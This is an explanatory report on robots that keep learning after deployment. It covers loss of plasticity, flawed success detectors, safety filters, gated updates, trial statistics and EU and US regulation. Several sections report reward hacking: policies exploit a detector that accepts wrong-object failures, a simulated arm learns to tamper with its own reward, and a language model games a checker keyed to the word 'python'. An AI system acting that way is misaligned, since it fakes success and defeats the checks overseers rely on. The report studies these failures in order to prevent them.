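Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks of equal difficulty, such as telling cats from houses. Networks that reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks performed about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th task.

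The same problem appeared in a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. When the ground's friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Smith and colleagues' quadruped runs at 33 control steps a second, so 20 million steps would take it about a week of continuous practice.

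Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. A unit that always outputs zero usually receives no gradient, so training can't reactivate it. The weights had also grown steadily. Dohare and colleagues' main remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values as training continues. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it largely preserved the robot's ability to adapt.

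*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for PPO. The policy outputs an average action and a spread, σ, which controls exploration and tends to shrink during training. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the loss in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the gradient becomes about 10 times larger and the curvature about 100 times larger, so a step size that used to be safe overshoots.

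A repeat of the changing-friction experiment used ordinary PPO but made σ follow the values it had taken in a run with a penalty on large weights. Controlling σ this way was enough on its own to match the benefit of the penalty. Shrinking the learning rate along with σ prevented collapse, but as with SmolVLA, that wasn't enough to make the robot learn. The reward stayed at about 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for methods that kept adapting.

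Grieco and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to reach targets, then locked its first joint and continued training. Policies that began this second stage with σ reset to 1.0 adapted within 100 rounds. On a real arm, one of them averaged 0.045 over 50 targets, compared with about −0.01 for policies without the reset, where a perfect score is 0.1. The policies learned in simulation, where wide exploratory movements do no damage. On a deployed robot, resetting σ would make the arm move much more erratically, and the SmolVLA results suggest that badly placed noise can destroy other skills.

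Performance can also decline after a successful recovery. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, updated simulated robots' policies after every step. The success rate of a quadruped with one leg disabled rose from 6% to a peak of about 97%. In another task, an arm had to push a cube to a target that had moved. With the best method, its success rate peaked at 78% but then fell to about 20%. The study doesn't establish whether loss of plasticity or unstable updates caused the decline.

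Tests with sudden changes may overstate how much plasticity a policy would lose on a robot whose joints wear slowly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most tests use abrupt changes and that smoother transitions reduce the loss. But the performance of Dohare and colleagues' robot collapsed even at constant friction, so abrupt changes can't be the only cause.

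The 2026 experiments on large pretrained policies have not shown a similar loss. In Zhu and colleagues' sequence, the policy scored about 11 points higher on the later tasks than when it learned each one alone. Hu and colleagues' policies kept learning new tasks with little forgetting through a sequence of 30. These results are encouraging, but 30 tasks is far fewer than the 2,000 used in the experiments where the problem appeared in image classifiers.

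### Rewarding the wrong drawer

A robot that practises without a person usually needs an automatic success detector, and the detector's mistakes become part of the training signal. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a simulated robot that learned to open a drawer using rewards from Robometer, a network that estimates progress and success from images. In all five training runs, the robot succeeded more often but also acted on the wrong object more often. Training with the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. Training with a second reward network, RoboReward-8B, increased both successes and wrong-object failures in all three runs.

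Robometer's success test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of real successes. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. If the same acceptance rates applied to those attempts, accepted real successes would make up 0.73 × 17.2 = 12.6% of all attempts, and accepted wrong-object failures would make up 0.89 × 14.1 = 12.5%. A policy trained to repeat accepted attempts would learn both behaviors about equally. It would then produce more of both, so the test would make more mistakes in total even if its acceptance rates stayed the same.

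Errors in the predicted reward can also keep a policy from learning the task at all. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut earned steadily more predicted reward but never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general-purpose vision-language models used as reward models failed mainly in this way. They tended to miss brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and give credit for being close to the goal, which a robot can exploit by holding a cup just above the shelf.

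Similar mistakes occur with images from real robots. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed to judge robot progress, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to another robot that had opened a drawer correctly.

Rewarding a policy for matching remembered images can similarly encourage it to idle in front of a view that already looks right, so Wu and colleagues had to add a penalty for idling when they trained Dejavu. A policy could also exploit TT-VLA's progress reward, but TT-VLA reloads the original policy before each episode, which stops the damage from accumulating.

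One remedy is to raise the detector's threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the reward model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives in 40 hand-labelled attempts. A higher threshold works when the detector assigns lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. It may not help with the drawer, where the wrong-object failures passed the test more often than the real successes did.

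A low error rate before training isn't enough either, because the policy can find the cases the checker gets wrong. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a language model was trained against a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and its true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another false trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The risk therefore depends on whether the policy can find the trigger and whether the trigger reliably earns reward. FIND's vision-language model judged 100 pairs of images correctly, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy after a policy has trained against it for months.

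People should therefore check a sample of approved attempts throughout training. This takes labour, and robot data alone may not reveal which attempts to check. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tried in simulation to identify false successes from the robot's motion. The useful signal was a velocity difference of about one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to detect.

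### Faulty sensors and shared data

A broken sensor can corrupt the reward even if the reward formula is correct. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulated a fault based on motion-sensor failures in legged robots. When the robot struck the ground hard while moving fast, the fault added ten times the contact force to its reward. A standard learning algorithm trained with this bonus did worse on the true reward than one trained without it.

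The paper also tested tampering by giving a simulated arm a small region of space where it could alter its own reward, as if by holding down a button. The arm was unlikely to find the region by chance, but once an ordinary target had appeared there, it consistently learned to exploit the region. So a fault that never showed up in early tests can start to matter when a robot's normal work changes.

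Pooling data across a fleet helps with some faults and worsens others. If 100 robots each have a camera that is slightly misaligned in a random direction, training on their combined data averages out much of the error. But if a software update shifts every camera in the same direction, the error stays the same size however many robots contribute. A shared success detector also causes the same error on every robot, because it counts the wrong drawer as a success on all of them.

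Even a small amount of bad data may spread a habit. In *Checking the Checkers*, six language models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without those examples also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. These are small samples, and language models differ from robots in many ways. The robot experiments above didn't measure how one robot's fault affects others that share its data.

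### Does safe behaviour survive?

Suppose engineers train a robot arm to stop whenever a hand enters its workspace, and the arm then spends a year improving at packing boxes. If hands rarely appear, its new data contains few examples of stopping. A reward for packed boxes doesn't encourage stopping and may penalise the delay. Policies forget other skills under these conditions, so the arm may also forget to stop.

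Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the training method would make a large difference. On tasks that were not part of the continued training, their policies' success rate rose from 51.5% to 57.1% with reinforcement learning and adapters, but fell to 1.1% with imitation. Stopping for a hand could follow either pattern, but these tests measured success at manipulation, so they don't show which. Replay would help only if the stored data included examples of stopping, and data from successful packing attempts might include none.

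Direct evidence from robots is missing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that existing systems do not explicitly prevent updates from removing safety-critical abilities, and they propose tracking a "safety-regression rate" over a robot's lifetime. In a basic experiment, researchers could train an arm to stop for a dummy hand, let it practise packing for several weeks without the hand, and then count how often it still stops for the hand.

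## How can updates be kept safe while the robot is acting?

Continued training might erase a habit such as stopping for a person's hand, so engineers need protection that doesn't depend on that habit. They can check each action before the robot executes it, limit how much an update can change the policy, or test the updated policy before adopting it.

### Checking each action

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides this filter into a monitor that measures how close the robot is to danger, a fallback controller that can always supply a safe action, and a rule for when the fallback takes over.

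A shield is a filter that checks each action against a simplified model of the task and overrides any that could lead to an unsafe state. A predictive filter instead simulates the next few moments before it allows an action. *Sim2CBF* (2026) does this with a physics simulator or a learned world model. Engineers can replace the simulator or world model without retraining the filter, which is useful when the robot's conditions change.

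A control barrier function is a number, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. The filter accepts an action only if

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, so h can lose at most a fraction γ of its value in one step. If the policy's action fails this test, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes.

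Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall, and h is its distance from the wall, d, in metres. It chooses a new speed, v, ten times a second, so its model predicts a next distance of d − 0.1v. With γ = 0.2, the condition becomes

d − 0.1v ≥ 0.8d, or v ≤ 2d

If a policy always commands 1 metre per second towards a wall, the filter allows that speed until the robot is 50 cm away. It then slows the robot to 0.5 metres per second at 25 cm and 0.1 at 5 cm, so the robot keeps getting closer but never touches the wall. The filter's condition doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the protection still holds after any update to them.

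### When the filter's model is wrong

The condition relies on the predicted next state. If the floor is wet and the robot slides 2 cm further than predicted in every step, the true next distance is 0.8d − 0.02. The robot then hits the wall less than a second after the filter starts to slow it, even though every command passed the test.

Engineers can allow for such errors by subtracting a margin, c, from the predicted value:

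h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

With a margin of c = 0.02, the speed limit becomes 2d − 0.2, which keeps the sliding robot off the wall. Within 10 cm of the wall, the limit is negative, so the robot has to drive backward to cancel the slide. If it can't reverse, no command satisfies the limit. A margin of 0.1 would also be safe, but on a dry floor the robot would stop 50 cm from the wall and could never reach a shelf beside it.

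*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a method that starts with a margin known to be large enough and tests smaller ones while the robot works. In the paper's worked example, a running score starts at 1. The method multiplies it by 1.05 after each step in which the error stays within the candidate margin and by 0.55 after each step in which it doesn't. If errors exceed the margin at least 10% of the time, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A score of 20 therefore justifies the smaller margin. Reaching it takes 62 steps if every error stays within the margin. If one error exceeds the margin, it takes 74 steps within the margin.

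This test remains valid even though the controller's behaviour affects the data, a problem that breaks many standard calibration methods. The score describes past risk, so Trakas and colleagues add a buffer for later increases. The guarantee fails if a change in the floor or the policy raises the risk by more than the buffer.

Another approach is to consider several models at once. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a bank of models that assume different conditions, such as different loads, winds and levels of friction, and scores each by its recent prediction errors. The filter allows an action only if it passes the barrier test under every model that fits the recent data nearly as well as the best one. In simulated flights with sudden wind reversals and an unknown load, a drone with this filter reached its goal safely from every starting position tried, while other adaptive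 and robust filters succeeded in 0% to 88% of cases. The safety guarantee holds only if at least one model still under consideration predicts outcomes at least as unsafe as the real ones. Engineers also have to choose by hand how many models to keep.

Some safety filters tolerate a moderate error in their model without adapting. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested one in simulation with friction 30% lower than the filter's model assumed. The filtered system was unsafe on 1 of 16 obstacle layouts, compared with 7 for the planner alone.

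### Blending a safe controller with the learner

Filters can also obstruct learning. When the fallback replaces an action, the result no longer depends on what the policy proposed, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. The critic is also harder to train, because very different proposals lead to the same outcome.

AutoSafe, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, mixes the two actions instead of switching between them:

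executed action = (1 − λ) × learner's action + λ × safe action

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge, and p controls how late the safe controller steps in. At m = 0.5, the safe controller's share of the action, λ, is 38% if p is 1 and less than 1% if p is 10. The learner adjusts p to earn more reward, so it can delay the intervention but can't avoid it, because λ is 1 at the edge for any p. Blending also reduces random exploration near danger. When λ is 0.9, the random variation in the action is a tenth of its usual size.

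The safe controller and safe region come from a linear model of the machine and a Lyapunov function, so the safety guarantee depends on how accurate the linear model is.

The table shows the average number of safety violations in simulation over five training runs.

| Method | Cart-pole | Drone | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 74 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Learned correction added to the safe controller | 16 | 1,259 | 523 |
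| Control barrier function | 44 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Hard switching to the safe controller | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the drone, AutoSafe also earned a return of 741, compared with 17.5 for hard switching. The barrier method did poorly partly because of its tuning. Cao and colleagues report that its optimisation often had no solution near the limits and that more tuning might help. AutoSafe's zero violations on the drone and quadruped depended on how early the safe controller took full control. At the loosest setting, it averaged one violation on each.

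The researchers then trained a policy on a real cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole by moving along a track. A small onboard computer ran the policy 50 times a second while a workstation sent it updated weights. In three runs, the policy improved while the system operated safely and relied less and less on the safe controller. Engineers have known the equations of a cart-pole for decades, but they would have no comparably accurate model of a humanoid carrying an unfamiliar load.

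### Restricting the update

A filter can stop an unsafe action, but it leaves the policy free to forget why the action was unsafe. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, restrict the weights themselves:

1. Engineers identify every state in which some action is unsafe, and mark the safe actions in each.
2. An algorithm finds a large box around the original weights, giving each weight its own permitted range. It carries these ranges through the network to find the lowest probability that any policy in the box could give to the safe actions.
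3. The policy trains on a new task as usual. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves any weight that has left the box back to the edge.

The certificate assumes that the robot always takes its most probable action. If two actions are safe in some state and their combined probability exceeds 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3. All the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. With M safe actions, the threshold for their combined probability is M/(1 + M).

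The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, at least one safe action in every state, and an original policy that already passes the test. The proof covers safety only on the original task. If an arm learns to pack boxes, the proof would show that it still stops for a hand, but not that its new packing movements are safe.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on grid worlds of 16 to 64 squares, using small networks. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake and must avoid holes, which move to different squares in the new task. On the largest grid, after ordinary training on the new task, the agent chose safely in only 49% of the original dangerous states. A penalty on changing important weights raised this to 79%, and SafeAdapt kept it at 100%. But SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task was 88%, compared with 100% for the other two methods.

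Real robots have far too many states to list. Dividing each of a quadruped's 12 joint angles into ten values gives a trillion postures, before counting speeds, loads or camera images. So although SafeAdapt shows that such a certificate is possible, it is far from certifying a policy like OpenVLA.

Most robot methods only limit the size of each update. A trust region limits how much one update can alter the probabilities of actions, and PPO's clipping has a similar purpose. But small changes add up. If each update can raise a probability by 20%, an unsafe action that starts at 1% can pass 50% after 22 updates. The ordinary training that made the policy forget to avoid the holes in the ice used PPO with this kind of clipping.

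Small residual actions, like the corrections in ResFiT, don't guarantee safety either. A correction capped at 2 cm is harmless in open space but can knock over a glass 1 cm from the gripper. The learned correction in the AutoSafe comparison started from a certified safe controller and still caused hundreds of violations on the drone and quadruped.

### Trying a policy before adopting it

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ROBO-COP, a system that treats each update as a candidate and adopts it only if it proves good enough. A vision-language model, called the orchestrator, writes programs that combine scripted movements with calls to a vision-language-action policy. As the robot works, the system saves each successful use of a skill, such as a good grasp, even if the robot later drops the object. Once it has saved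 enough examples of a skill that keeps failing, it fine-tunes a candidate policy.

The candidate then takes part in the robot's next few attempts at the task, 10 on the real robot and up to 25 in simulation. The old policy stays available as a fallback. The system adopts the candidate only if

- task success is no more than 10 percentage points below its recent level,
- no skill that an earlier update added has fallen by more than 10 points, where there is enough data to check, and
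- a language model that reviews the records confirms that the candidate itself performed the skills it trained for.

VANE's test on a shadow copy compared image predictions, whereas here the candidate has to move real objects. Testing on real objects gives better evidence, but it exposes the robot to the candidate's mistakes.

The real tests covered three tasks, each with 50 learning attempts and 20 final tests from new starting positions.

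| Task | Decision | Same system, frozen policy | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a pot's lid to a towel and its contents to a plate | Adopted | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Cup and tape | Tried and reverted | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Put mustard in a bowl and carrots in a pot | Never trained | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The adopted update doubled success from 35% to 70%. If the trials were independent and the two systems equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. The rejected candidate did little harm, since success during learning was 44%, compared with 46% for the frozen policy. On the third task, the researchers forced an update and installed it without trials, and success fell to 4 of 20. They take this to confirm that waiting was right, but a gap of that size would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

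Across ten simulated tasks, success averaged 73.8% with ROBO-COP, 64.8% with a frozen policy, and 65.8% with regular updates adopted without trials. ROBO-COP rejected 5 of 12 candidate updates. However, on three of the six tasks where it adopted an update, it finished 6 to 18 points below the frozen policy. Differences in the orchestrator's notes may explain some of this, but passing the trials did not guarantee an improvement.

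### What ten trials can show

Ten trials can expose a candidate that fails most of the time, but they are much less reliable for detecting a moderate decline. Suppose the old policy succeeds 40% of the time and the candidate 20%. Under the 10-point rule, the candidate needs at least 3 successes in 10 trials to pass, and it has a 32% chance of doing so. With 25 trials, its chance of passing falls to 11%. ROBO-COP's other checks should catch some of these candidates, but the system can also try up to three candidates per task. If all three were this bad, there would be a 69% chance that at least one passed the 10-trial success check.

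Rare failures are even harder to detect in a few trials. Suppose an update raises the chance that an arm breaks a glass from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100. The updated policy would still have about a 90% chance of completing ten trials without breaking a glass.

A perfect record over a few trials is weak evidence that a policy rarely fails. According to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), ten successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100% for the true success rate. Gao and colleagues put the lower limit at 83.2% after 20 successes in 20 trials. The error-bar formula in many textbooks would give an interval of zero width in both cases, as if failure were impossible. *CORE-RL* (2026) therefore recommends exact binomial intervals for failure rates near zero.

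The number of clean trials, n, needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f comes from

(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 29 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |

A failure during testing raises the number of tests needed, and every new update restarts the count. A robot that updates daily can't spend 50 hours testing each version.

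Comparing two policies also takes more trials than researchers usually run. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task to detect differences smaller than 10 points.

Engineers can save some of this effort by checking the results after every trial and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, provided they use a test designed for repeated checking. They can also record more than success or failure. For example, if the arm logs how close it came to the glass on every attempt, engineers can notice the gap shrinking before anything breaks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines repeated checking with this more detailed kind of record.

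### Objections to these protections

A fallback can hide a policy's decline, as Anisimov and colleagues warn about shields. If a filter catches 99% of unsafe actions and an update raises the policy's unsafe proposals from 1 in 1,000 steps to 100 in 1,000, the accident rate rises from 1 in 100,000 steps to 1 in 1,000. Even so, the robot will probably run for the first few hundred steps without an accident. ROBO-COP therefore scores the candidate's own calls separately from the finished task. For a filter, engineers can count interventions. AutoSafe's λ is a less reliable gauge, because it falls both when the learner becomes safer and when the learner raises p. Engineers could tell which had happened by running the updated policy in simulation with the filter switched off.

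ROBO-COP's orchestrator keeps notes on what works, which can also become outdated when the policy changes. For example, a note might advise using a scripted grasp because the policy's grasps kept failing. After an update, that advice could stop the robot from ever discovering that the new policy grasps well. If a candidate policy is rejected, notes about its failures would be wrongly applied to the old policy once it returned. ROBO-COP therefore marks such advice as unverified after accepting or rejecting a candidate, so the orchestrator can test it again.

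This doesn't correct errors in the reviewer's judgement. The same language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, runs the orchestrator, requests training and reviews candidates, so a mistake it makes in one role could recur in another. Han and colleagues recommend keeping the final tests outside the update loop, so that their results can't influence the updates being tested.

Rollback restores the old weights, but it can't undo physical damage such as a broken glass, no matter how good the monitor is. During its trial, a candidate policy therefore still needs an action filter, which ROBO-COP's adoption test doesn't provide.

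Strict limits can prevent the adaptation the robot needs. AutoSafe lets engineers make the safe controller take over earlier. In sensitivity tests, the drone's return peaked at 741 with a moderate setting and fell to 10 at the strictest, when the safe controller did everything. The quadruped's return fell steadily from 3,485 to 1,417 as the setting became stricter. SafeAdapt has a similar problem because its box may not contain a policy that can do the new task.

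Limits can loosen as evidence accumulates, as they do in the method of Trakas and colleagues, but the amount of evidence required should depend on the possible harm. A few dozen attempts without a failure may justify a new way of gripping a plastic cup. The limit on how hard the arm may press against a person should not change, however well the policy has performed.

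## How are robots that change after approval tested and regulated?

Before a factory can safely use a robot arm, someone has to show that the arm won't injure people. The evidence usually comes from tests of one version of the software, together with a monitor and a fallback that engineers designed for that version. A single software update can make the test results, the monitor and the fallback less reliable.

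Suppose a robot arm moves at up to 0.5 metres per second when it passes its tests. Its monitor raises an alarm when the motion is unusual for that version, and its fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s², which stops the arm within 5 cm. After a month of practice, the arm has learned to pack boxes faster and moves at 0.8 metres per second. The tests did not cover this speed. The monitor's threshold is also based on slower movements, so it may raise constant false alarms until somebody switches it off. The arm now needs 12.8 cm to stop, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

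If each of the three protections missed one dangerous event in ten, and their failures were independent, one event in 1,000 would get past all three. If they failed together, as many as one in ten could get past.

### Rules for machines that keep learning

In the European Union, machinery law covers most industrial robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It includes rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour":

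- Before sale, the manufacturer must assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
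- Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data about their safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for one year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess any self-evolving component that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A network that detects hands near a robot's arm therefore performs a safety function, but a policy that only packs boxes and relies on that detector to protect people probably doesn't. If engineers train the packing policy to stop for hands, it performs a safety function too. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep safety functions out of the part that learns.

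The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the rules depend on a system's capability as well as when it learns, in which case a safety network with fixed parameters might also count. Most deployed systems have fixed parameters, so the choice of reading affects whether the rules cover them.

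Official guidance could settle this, but it is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. In October, the editors had still not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The guidance won't be legally binding, but manufacturers who want to sell a learned safety component in January have little else to rely on.

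### What changed in 2026

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data quality, human oversight and robustness. Robots would have had to meet these as well as EU machinery law. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, removed machinery from most of the AI Act and delayed the high-risk rules for everything else. The European Commission must now add matching AI requirements to machinery law.

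| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in certain products, such as medical devices, and the new AI requirements in machinery law |

For about 18 months, a factory robot will therefore have to meet the rules on self-evolving behaviour but not the fuller AI requirements. A surgical robot that counts as a medical device stays under the AI Act.

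### When does learning create a new product?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

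Systems that keep learning get an exception for changes the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording might cover a frozen policy with a latent context, which Niu and colleagues would not call learning.

A system's risks can also change while its weights stay the same. In one of CERRE's examples, a company adjusts a recruitment system's scoring settings through the vendor's interface, without new code or training data. For a robot, the equivalent might be a growing memory of past attempts, like the one in Dejavu.

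The Machinery Regulation has a narrower definition. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The arm that moved too fast for its brake might not meet all these conditions. Even if it didn't count as a new product, it would still be unlawful because it would break the rule against learned changes that lead to hazards.

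The AI Act's exception for continued learning is in Article 43, which the Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry over into machinery law. Whether a factory robot that keeps learning needs a new assessment will therefore depend mainly on what changes the manufacturer "foresaw".

Adaptation is most useful in conditions that nobody foresaw, so a manufacturer can't list every floor, load and broken joint in advance. But it can limit what the robot does in response, for example by setting a maximum speed and force and a fixed workspace. These limits work well for physical hazards that a separate controller can measure. They are less useful for showing that a policy will still recognise a person's hand after a year of adapting during packing work.

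### Approving a range of changes in advance

The United States has a more developed procedure for medical devices. Since 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and how they are likely to affect safety. The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application for each one.

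A plan for the packing arm might allow changes only to a small adapter. Each new version would still have to stop for a dummy hand and would have to complete 299 trials without a failure, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If it failed either test, the previous version would stay in use.

This suits updates between tasks. An update during a task leaves no time for 299 trials, so a plan could cover only the updating procedure and the range of results it may produce. That range is easy to specify when the robot infers a few numbers that people can interpret. For example, a plan could limit RoboAda's estimate of an arm's strength to between 0.3 and 1.6 times normal. A plan can't limit changes to a million weights so simply.

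CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad plan means fewer new assessments, but its value depends on evidence across the whole range it covers, and testing the extremes of that range may cost more than reassessing a few updates later.

Updating one system can also cause problems in others that use its output. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk. Its maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, within an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. A second system uses the risk score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. Both may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them, so the ward alarm can perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

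A robot's monitor depends on its policy in much the same way, so a change plan should require engineers to test the policy, monitor and fallback together after updating any of them.

A plan also needs a fixed baseline. If it allows each weekly version to be 2 percentage points worse than the last, the robot can lose 52 points in six months without failing a check. The AI Act avoids this in principle by referring back to the original assessment. Engineers can do the same by comparing every candidate with both the originally approved version and the current one.

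### Robots that balance and aircraft that learn

The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, concentrates on functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, which engineers can verify separately from the program that performs the robot's task. This approach works well even when the policy changes, as long as the safety functions don't depend on it. However, it leaves open how to retest the policy itself after each update.

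Humanoids make it harder to keep safety functions separate from the learned policy. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a normal stop ends by cutting power to the motors, but a standing humanoid without power falls over. The regulation also allows a stop that leaves the power on, provided that the stopped condition is monitored and maintained. A humanoid stopped this way has to keep balancing. If a learned policy does the balancing, the stop depends on that policy, and an update that makes the robot walk faster could make it worse at standing still. There is a good argument that such a policy performs a safety function and needs outside assessment. ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that balance actively, was still in development in 2025.

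Aviation has been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze beforehand, and excludes learning in operation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven articles of aviation law that, after the 2026 changes, require rule-makers to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, but none of them sets a rule for learning in flight.

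### What an evaluation should report

Even a regulator willing to approve a range of changes would struggle to judge the evidence from most current studies. Nguyen and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate humanoids under continuous change. Of the eight groups of earlier surveys they compared, three treated evaluation over a system's lifetime as a central concern, but none of these was about systems with bodies. The four groups that focused on robots or robot policies did not cover lifetime evaluation.

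Besides tracking the loss of safety-critical abilities, they propose measuring how quickly a robot adapts, how much it forgets and how much its performance suffers during the transition. Final scores don't show the last of these. Two arms might both succeed 90% of the time after 100 attempts under new conditions, even though one failed 60 of those attempts and the other failed 90.

Averages can also hide the robots that matter most, the ones that get worse. If ten robots start at 70%, and nine improve to 80% while one falls to 20%, the average still rises to 74%.

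| What to report | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Performance during adaptation | Failures and safety violations from the first attempt onwards |
| Performance afterwards | Success of the saved version in fresh trials |
| Harm when nothing has changed | The same method on a healthy robot in familiar conditions |
| Worst cases | Results for every task and robot, including the lowest |
| Human interventions | Number, duration and reason |
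| Old skills | Repeat tests of earlier tasks and safety behaviour |
| Version history | A log from which engineers can restore any version |

The third row needs its own test because several of the methods compared with RoboAda made a healthy robot perform worse. Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can undermine safety, so a robot shouldn't score better for having fewer interventions if nobody stepped in when it needed help.

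Studies should also state what they reset between attempts. Han and colleagues propose four levels of evidence. At L0, the robot adapts within a task and discards the change afterwards, as TT-VLA does. L1 requires a gain that lasts into later, independent attempts. At L2, the system revises its own learning process and continues to use the revision. L3 requires evidence that the revised process learns better than the old one from the same starting point and with the same resources. These levels describe how much a study has shown and do not measure safety, so a harmless L0 method may suit a factory better than an L1 method that occasionally makes the robot fail to stop.

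Engineers need to save the monitor's settings, the fallback and any stored memories in the version log along with each version of the policy's weights. Restoring last month's policy while keeping this month's monitor would recreate the mismatch that made the faster arm dangerous. The Machinery Regulation's five-year log covers versions of safety software "uploaded" after sale, and it is unclear whether that includes weights that a robot computes for itself.

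Small updates take less space to store. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a policy with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, so daily copies for five years would fill about 26 terabytes. Daily copies of VANE's prompts over the same period would fit in half a gigabyte.
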